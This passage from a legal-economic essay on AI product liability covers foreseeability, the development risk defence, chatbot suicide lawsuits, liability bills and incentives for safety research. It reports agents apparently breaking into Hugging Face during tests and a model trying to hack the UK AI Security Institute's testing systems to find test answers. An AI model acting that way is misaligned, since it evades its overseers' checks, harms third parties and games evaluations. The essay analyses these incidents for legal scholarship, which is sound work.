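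In *Feldman*, the court put the burden on the manufacturer to prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available or obtainable, because the manufacturer was better placed to know. It held the manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in the field and required it to warn later users once a danger became knowable. If reports of stained teeth reached a manufacturer halfway through a child's treatment, it could be liable for the later doses but not the earlier ones. This is close to the European defence, although "reasonably" obtainable information is a less demanding standard than the most advanced accessible knowledge.

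In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an electrician at a naval shipyard said he had breathed in asbestos while others fitted and removed insulation nearby. California's highest court allowed the manufacturers to present evidence that the danger was neither known nor knowable when they sold the material. Without that evidence, it reasoned, strict liability would turn manufacturers into insurers of their products. The court denied that allowing this evidence reduced strict liability to negligence, because a company that reasonably decided a known risk was too small to mention would still have to pay for failing to warn. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about the sleeping pill Halcion, the same court treated knowability as part of what the claimant must prove.

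*Anderson* applies to claims about warnings, so claimants can avoid it by relying on the consumer expectations test. In *Morton v. Owens-Corning* (1995), a California appeals court held that evidence of what the maker could have known is irrelevant under that test. The pedestrian could therefore win a claim that people expect pavement robots not to charge at them, even if a claim that the company should have warned about reflections failed.

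Montana's Supreme Court rejected the knowability argument in *Sternhagen v. Dow* (1997). Charles Sternhagen used the herbicide 2,4-D while working for a crop-spraying business around 1950, and died of cancer in 1981. A federal court hearing his estate's claim asked the Montana court whether the manufacturers could introduce evidence that nobody could have known of the danger. The Montana court refused, and treated manufacturers as if they knew even of undiscoverable dangers. This is hindsight liability, the rule the European Commission proposed in 1976. Under it, the robot's maker would be liable no matter how obscure the fault, though the pedestrian would still have to prove that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused the injury.

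Some legislatures have written the opposite rule into statute. Missouri's section 537.764 gives a manufacturer a complete defence to a strict liability claim for failure to warn if the product's danger "was not known and could not reasonably be discovered" when it went on sale. The manufacturer has the burden of proof, and the injured person can still sue for negligence. Missouri calls this defence "state of the art", but Nebraska's statute uses that phrase to mean the best technology reasonably available.

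### How much must the maker foresee?

Where foreseeability matters, the outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the risk, as it did in the English blood case. Rane's example is *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), a Mississippi case. A young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of one machine with its fur soaked, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have predicted what the rat did, but the court held the company liable because an explosion is the kind of accident that a careful person expects from gasoline near a flame.

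Rane applies this reasoning to AI. If developers know that certain models behave erratically, erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, whatever bizarre form it takes.

"Gasoline may explode" describes one kind of accident, while "the model may misbehave" covers harms as different as a bad recipe, a broken leg and a blackout. If the risk is described that broadly, the foreseeability test excludes nothing. But if the pedestrian had to show that someone could have foreseen the exact accident, then by the same rule the company in the rat case should have won. The Mississippi court also had an easier question, because the company had plainly been careless and the judges only had to decide whether the strange chain of events excused it. In a design claim, foreseeability helps to decide whether the maker did anything wrong at all.

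Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010) suggests a way to choose the description. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because handing over the gun was wrong because it might go off, not because it was heavy.

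For the robot, this means identifying the missing precaution and asking what it would have guarded against. Suppose a cheap sensor could have cut the motor whenever a person came too close. The sensor would have worked no matter how the robot misread the street, so the pedestrian need only show that the company could have foreseen some such mistake. The reflection would not matter, just as the rat did not. But if only a test with wet shop windows would have prevented the accident, the pedestrian should have to show that someone had reason to think of reflections. It is fair to describe the risk broadly when the maker left out a precaution that guards against many kinds of mistake. As general safeguards improve, this reasoning makes it harder for developers to argue that an accident was unforeseeable.

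The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of what a maker could have known. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and benchmarks had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Knowing that a model can break into a company is different from knowing that it will. However, properly isolating a model during tests guards against a break-in regardless of why the model attempts one. If poor isolation was the failure, OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

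Later developers will find it even harder to argue that they could not have foreseen a model trying to hack its way to a test answer, because this kind of failure is now documented. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a July report by the UK's AI Security Institute about a model that tried to breach the institute's own testing systems to find answers to an impossible task.

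In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI errors are less random than they look. They modelled a chatbot drafting a legal brief. In their calculation, the model produced six correct pieces of legal analysis and then invented a case, at a point they could compute. They conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. This is right, but court cases about invented citations already show that chatbots produce them, and the calculation adds little. It uses one simplified component of a language model and a few numbers that the researchers assigned themselves, so it does not show that a developer could have predicted a particular fabrication in a real system.

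### Chatbots in court

Lawsuits over suicides have brought these questions before American judges. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died in 2024. According to George Mason University (2026), her core allegation is that "personalized" chatbot content contributed to his decision to kill himself.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. On negligence, she held that Garcia had adequately alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk of harm. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling contains no finding about what the company knew or could have known. In January 2026 the parties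 told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury would decide the point. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the company had filed for bankruptcy by October.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, and that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" rather than an unforeseen edge case. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. The parents also plead California's consumer expectations test, which could make the company's knowledge irrelevant.

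OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI blames, among other things, "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. That claim concerns the user's behaviour rather than the model's. A company may fully expect distressed teenagers to confide in its chatbot and still be surprised by how the chatbot replies. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The post does not prove what the company knew while Raine was using ChatGPT, but OpenAI would struggle to argue that this weakness was unknowable in a case about conversations that took place after the post.

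By August 2026, Axios had counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Restrepo and colleagues point to a related social media case, *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims about algorithmic design go forward. Like the ruling in *Garcia*, it allowed claims to proceed without deciding whether they were true.

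It is unclear how much strict liability will help claimants. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release or monitoring, and foreseeability would again be central. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they could foresee. The paper proposes that courts examine how the system pursued its goals and what safety measures it had, as evidence of the human choices behind its conduct.

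Agents that act on their own make the problem more acute. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in September on a suit over the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and on Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told the agent to hack anything. In the same article, the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

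### Bills in Congress and Altman's proposal

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, so gaps in liability law matter more. The most detailed attempt to fill them is the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue AI developers in federal court.

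The bill is ambiguous about unforeseeable risks. A claimant who alleges careless design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced "foreseeable risks of harm". A claimant who alleges a missing warning must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Both claims fail if the risk was unforeseeable, as they would under the Third Restatement.

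But section 101(d) also makes developers strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defective product, even if they "exercised all possible care". This claim requires the product's use or misuse to be foreseeable, but not the risk. Read literally, it would make developers liable for dangers nobody could have discovered, as in *Sternhagen*. A court might not read it that way, because the wording closely follows section 402A. The main text of that section does not mention foreseeability, but comment j and later decisions brought it in. The bill does not define a defective condition, so judges would have to decide.

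The definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that emergent behaviour was not part of its design. But classing the behaviour as design could also lead claimants to use the test that requires a foreseeable risk. If the sponsors want developers to be liable for unforeseeable behaviour, they should say so in the section on strict liability.

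The National Law Review reports that the bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, and expects objections that this is unfair. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Leake Andersson, explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. Defence lawyers would argue about whether Missouri's statutory defence conflicts with it. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists it as introduced.

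Stanciuc describes two newer proposals that respond to the hacking incidents. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable for not reasonably restricting their models' ability to hack, while a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Trahan's draft would not necessarily impose hindsight liability, because *Anderson* shows that a law can disregard a maker's care and still excuse it for unknowable risks. Porcaro would instead use an existing doctrine and treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. Courts apply that doctrine to activities such as blasting, where people are liable for the damage however careful they were. But the 2010 Restatement limits it to uncommon activities that pose a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes care. A cyberattack by an experimental agent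 might qualify, but everyday chatbots probably would not.

OpenAI has supported quite different rules within a few months. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. The bill is more generous to developers than any state-of-the-art defence, because it could excuse one that carelessly missed a danger. Anthropic backed an opposing bill, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

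After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc, relaying a report by Politico, likens it to the broader liability law that Kim van Sparrentak wants in Europe. The reported outline leaves open whether developers would be strictly liable or could argue that a particular attack was unforeseeable. If liability depended on capability, that argument would be harder to make, since a company that knows its model can hack already knows the main danger. The difficult case would be a model that seemed incapable of an attack in every test and then carried one out.

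## Does the defence discourage safety research?

Whether a model passes every test depends partly on how hard its developer has looked for faults. In *Beshada*, the New Jersey court expected liability for unknowable dangers to encourage safety research, though it retreated from that position two years later in *Feldman*. Critics of the European defence argue, conversely, that if the law excuses defects nobody could have discovered, a developer gains little by making them discoverable. Publishing a new test may even hurt the developer, because the test becomes part of the knowledge that courts will use to judge its next model.

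In *AI-powered Medical Devices and the Development Risk Defense*, Parziale (2025) applies this critique to a device that works well at first, keeps learning, and then starts giving patients wrong information. He thinks the 2024 directive gives the manufacturer good reason to act once the danger is known or knowable. The first patients are less well protected, because the manufacturer can argue that the device was defective from the outset and that nobody could have found the defect. In his view, this gives manufacturers a reason not to test in ways that expand "the objective state of the art".

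In an older and broader version of the critique, Stolker (1990) warned in *Objections to the Development Risk Defence* that the defence might tempt a less scrupulous producer to do as little research as possible and launch quickly. But he also recognised that if more research would have revealed the defect, the defect was discoverable and the producer is liable. His difficulty was deciding how much research to require, such as whether the producer must do one more year or five.

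That reply answers the critique where a suitable test already exists, but not where new tests must be invented, and AI needs a great deal of that work.

Economic theory suggests that liability should encourage safety research. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability gives an uninsured firm the right incentive to learn about the risks it creates. The firm pays for all the harm it causes, so it saves money whenever information helps it prevent some. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, applies this argument to AI. He points out that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and that negligence law only requires developers to follow well-established safety practices, so only strict liability rewards them for finding better ones. Weil is writing about American law,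 but the European defence also weakens the incentive to do safety research, though less than negligence law does, because it frees developers from liability for defects that accessible knowledge could not reveal.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden defect that would cause €100m of harm. If the defect exists, research costing €4m would have a 60% chance of finding it, and fixing it would cost €1m. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that every victim sues and that the developer cares only about money.

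With no defence, a developer that does no research has a 10% chance of paying €100m, so its expected cost is €10m. A developer that does the research spends €4m on it. It then has a 6% chance of finding a defect and paying €1m to fix it (€0.06m on average), and a 4% chance of missing one and paying €100m (€4m on average). Its expected cost is €8.06m, so doing the research is cheaper. The table repeats the calculation for two versions of the defence.

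| Rule | Expected cost without research | Expected cost with research | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | €10m | €8.06m | Research |
| Defence covers whatever nobody has found | €0 | €4.06m | No research |
| Defence fails if existing methods would have found the defect | €6m | €4.06m | Research |

The real defence is closer to the third rule than to the second, which is the one critics fear. Under the third rule, a developer that skips the research pays for the 60% of defects that the research would have caught.

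But the third rule works only if the method already exists. If the €4m is the cost of inventing the method, the defect is undiscoverable until somebody spends the money. The figures are then €0 and €4.06m again, and the developer does nothing. The research would still be worth doing, because for €4m it would save €5.94m (an expected loss of 6% of €100m, less the cost of the fixes). So the critique is right only about methods that have yet to be invented.

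Stolker also reports the opposite worry, that without the defence a producer would think "I'm liable anyway!" and stop doing research. But in the first row of the table, a developer that is liable anyway saves €100m each time it prevents the accident, so it still has a reason to do research. The worry is justified only when the developer would not bear the whole loss.

### Firms that cannot pay and products that never launch

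Many AI companies are small. A hypothetical start-up could pay at most €30m in damages, whether or not it had paid for research. Without research, it expects to lose 10% of €30m, or €3m. With research, it expects to lose €5.26m: €4m for the research, €0.06m for fixes and €1.2m (4% of €30m) for the defects it misses. It skips the research even when there is no defence, because most of the harm it might cause would fall on other people. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a term that appears in Shavell's survey *liability for accidents* (2008).

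Large companies have the same problem if the harm is large enough. Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. He imagines an AI system that uses deception to recruit people for a drug trial, in which 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the court finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

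Such a rule would give large developers a reason to investigate dangers that no ordinary judgment could make them pay for. But it would require a change in American law, which generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and someone would have to estimate the 0.2%. Another problem, raised in a discussion under Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that companies might prevent the small accidents that trigger the damages without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

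Liability can also stop a useful product from being launched. Suppose a different developer, with plenty of money, expects €6m of profit before paying for research, fixes or damages. Without the defence, its cheapest option costs €8.06m, so it abandons the release. If users would have gained another €20m, society loses a product worth €26m in total that would have cost €8.06m in research, fixes and harm.

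*The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) gives this as a drawback of strict liability and notes that it strengthens the case for public support of innovation. Weil would also rather subsidise valuable AI directly than let developers leave victims to bear the cost of accidents. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examined how liability based on later knowledge affects manufacturers' incentives. Ben-Shahar's *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (2005) lists the published version of that paper among studies showing that liability for products once thought safe can hinder efforts to bring safer products to market.

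The third rule in the table does better here if the method already exists. The developer does the research, releases the product and keeps €1.94m. But victims of the defects missed by the research bear an expected €4m of uncompensated harm.

### What surveys and patents show

Industry has long argued that removing the defence would stifle innovation. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, examined that claim for the European Commission in *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, published in 2004. Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues contacted 291 companies, consumer groups, insurers, lawyers and governments, and received 89 replies. Only 24 of the 162 companies and producers' associations they contacted replied. The researchers also held telephone interviews and two workshops.

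The study favoured keeping the defence. It predicted that removing it would encourage small improvements and better manufacturing processes but reduce basic research and radical innovation. The evidence for this was mostly theory and opinion. On a scale from −2 to 2, producers agreed that removing the defence would prevent innovation (1.30 on average), while consumer groups disagreed (−0.64). Producers agreed much less strongly that firms are unable to advance the state of the art (0.31). This matters because the case for excusing undiscoverable defects is weaker if firms could have made them discoverable.

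Firms' behaviour was less alarming than their predictions. Alaimo and colleagues found no evidence that innovation had suffered where the defence was unavailable. Finland, which has never allowed the defence, ranked well above the European average for innovation, although many Finnish exports went to countries that did allow it. Of the producers who answered, 94% took no special precautions when exporting to countries without the defence, and insurers did not ask about such exports.

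These findings are also a problem for the critics, because removing the defence may not produce much extra safety research if firms hardly notice whether it applies. Page, an American law professor who wanted strict liability for unknown product risks, expected it to create only a "modest incentive" to improve safety. However, a company that ignores the rules in Finland and Luxembourg because they are small markets might still respond if the whole European Union abolished the defence for AI.

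American studies have better data but address a different question. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending in the 1980s. It estimated that liability raised research intensity by 15% at the average level of liability costs but lowered it at very high levels. Because the study compared different firms and did not follow a change in the law, part of the relationship could arise because firms doing more research sell newer products, which may cost more to insure.

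Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a case closer to an experiment. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Other suppliers, fearing similar lawsuits, began to withdraw from the implant market. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. The 2019 version of their paper reports that implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Polymer patenting did not fall significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

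The AI industry has a similar structure, since a few large laboratories supply models to many small companies. If the delivery robot's maker went bankrupt, injured pedestrians would seek compensation from the company that supplied its model. That company might then stop selling to robot makers, and its own research would continue much as before. This is a reason to be careful about who bears the liability, but it gives little reason either way on whether to excuse undiscoverable defects, because DuPont's difficulty was being sued over another company's product.

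Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that defendants became about 40% less likely to seek approval for new products in the category under litigation. The decline ended soon after the lawsuits did, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer, which is the closest this research comes to measuring an effect on safety work.

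These studies count research spending, patents and new products. None measures AI safety research, and none of the American ones isolates the effect of a defence for undiscoverable defects. AI developers publish much of their safety research as papers or keep it to themselves, so a company could cut its search for hidden faults while its patents and total research budget grew. Parziale suggests using Europe's different national liability rules as "living laboratories". This is worth trying, but AI developers tend to sell the same model in every country, and Alaimo and colleagues had already found that cross-border trade made national comparisons nearly useless.

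### Reasons not to write things down

A company can also do research and avoid recording the results. Alaimo and colleagues cite reports that American firms discussed defects orally because they feared an internal memo might end up in court. This was inefficient, and the faulty design often stayed unchanged.

The defence gives European developers a motive not to record suspected faults, since a memo describing one is good evidence that somebody could have discovered it. Abolishing the defence would weaken this motive, because a strictly liable company must pay regardless of what it knew. Some motive would remain, since the memo could still help a claimant prove negligence or show that the product was defective. The 2024 directive lets a court presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, but this does not help if the company never recorded its suspicions.

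The problem gets worse after a product is on sale, as Ben-Shahar's work on recalls explains. A recall prevents future injuries, but it also acts as a public admission of fault that prompts claims for past ones. Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and thousands of lawsuits followed. Nobody had sued over Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol before the company withdrew it, but within a year there were close to 15,000 suits.

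In Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer receives an early sign that its product may be dangerous and can pay for a study that would show whether it is. The study is valuable only if the manufacturer would act on the result. If the lawsuits after a recall would cost more than the recall saves, the manufacturer leaves the product on sale even when it knows the danger, so it has no reason to pay for the study. Heavier liability can therefore reduce safety research after the sale. Ben-Shahar proposes reducing the liability of manufacturers in this position.

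The effect depends on victims not knowing what harmed them. A heart attack has many possible causes, so most Vioxx patients would never have suspected the drug without the recall. A pedestrian hit by a robot knows what happened, so a recall would tell them little. Someone whose health has slowly worsened after months of bad advice from a chatbot is more like the Vioxx patients. Abolishing the defence is therefore more likely to encourage research into accidents than into slow or hidden harms.

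Keeping the defence can also discourage safety research. On the stricter reading of the 2024 directive, a developer that still controls its model loses the defence for later injuries once it finds the fault that causes them. If it stops looking, it may keep the defence as long as nobody else has found the fault and no known method would have exposed it.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to abolish the defence for AI. Parziale thinks member states could do this for self-learning medical devices under Article 18, since they have considerable freedom to decide what is in the public interest. He also expects manufacturers of such devices to find the defence hard to use, so abolition might change few judgments. Abolition would mainly give solvent developers a reason to invent new tests. It would do nothing for the start-up with €30m, and it would stop the release of the product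 that earns €6m.

Abolishing the defence would also leave some worthwhile research unfunded, because rivals share the benefits. Suppose three developers each face the risk in the example, and a new testing method would cost €10m to invent. It would save each of them €5.94m, or €17.82m in total, but no developer would pay €10m to save €5.94m, and each would prefer to wait for another to do it. Weil accepts that safety research has this problem and suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government funding.

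Alaimo and colleagues proposed a smaller change, keeping the defence but withdrawing it from producers that had been negligent in assessing and reducing development risks. To use the defence, a developer would then have to show that it had made a serious research effort and that the defect was undiscoverable. This again raises Stolker's question about one year or five. The developer in the example should be willing to spend up to €5.94m, but that figure depends on probabilities that the example supplies and that nobody can calculate for a kind of fault that has never been seen. Legislators could instead require developers to spend a fixed share of their budgets on looking for new kinds of failure, which would be cruder but easier to check.

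Individual countries probably can't make the defence conditional on testing. France once refused the defence to producers that failed to act on a defect discovered within ten years of the sale, but in 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled that the 1985 directive did not allow this condition. The 2024 directive also prevents states from departing from its rules unless it says they may, and it is unclear whether Article 18 would let them impose a duty to test.

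Compulsory insurance deals best with companies that cannot pay damages. If the start-up had to insure the full €100m, a fair premium would be €10m without research and €4m with it. Including the cost of the research and fixes, the start-up would pay €8.06m if it did the research and €10m if it did not, so it would have the same incentive as a rich company. This works only if the insurer checks the research and adjusts the premium, because with a flat premium the start-up would save nothing by testing. The developer must also be liable. An insurer has no reason to charge for harm that the defence excuses, so compulsory insurance cannot encourage the invention of new tests while the defence remains. Weil would require more cover as models become more dangerous, and a developer could not release its model unless it could afford that cover or set aside enough money of its own.

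It is uncertain whether insurers would offer the cover. Stolker cites a committee of European insurers that thought development risks would generally be insurable and estimated premiums for medicines at 0.05% to 0.6% of sales, or about 1 to 15 cents on a $25 drug. But the committee assumed that the law would cap liability. Alaimo and colleagues concluded that nobody would insure development risks in the industries where they matter most. *Products Liability Law and Insurance Profitability* discusses a finding that premiums were lower in American states with product liability statutes, some of which included a state-of-the-art defence, but casts doubt on it because those states' laws and economies varied so much. With AI, an insurer could also face thousands of claims at once, because every copy of a model has the same faults.

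Stolker's preferred compromise was to drop the defence and cap liability. A cap would make insurance easier to buy, but a low one would remove the incentive for safety research. With a cap of €30m, even the richest developer in the example would expect to pay €3m without research and €5.26m with it, so it would skip the research.

Compensation funds help victims whom the defence leaves unpaid. Ireland set up a tribunal for women who had caught hepatitis C from infected blood products. Fondazione Rosselli's *Study on the economic impact of development risk clause* reports that the defence was the main reason they had not sued under the product liability statute. Alaimo and colleagues recommended European funds, perhaps one for each industry, financed by public and private money. In the example, such a fund could cover the €4m of expected harm that existing methods cannot prevent, and the €6m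 product could still go on sale if the developer contributed less than its remaining €1.94m of profit.

A fund that charged every developer the same amount would give none of them a reason to do more research. Charging less to developers that publish new testing methods would help, as long as they saved more than they would have to spend to meet the higher standard that followed. The fund could also pay for the €10m method that none of the three developers would buy alone.
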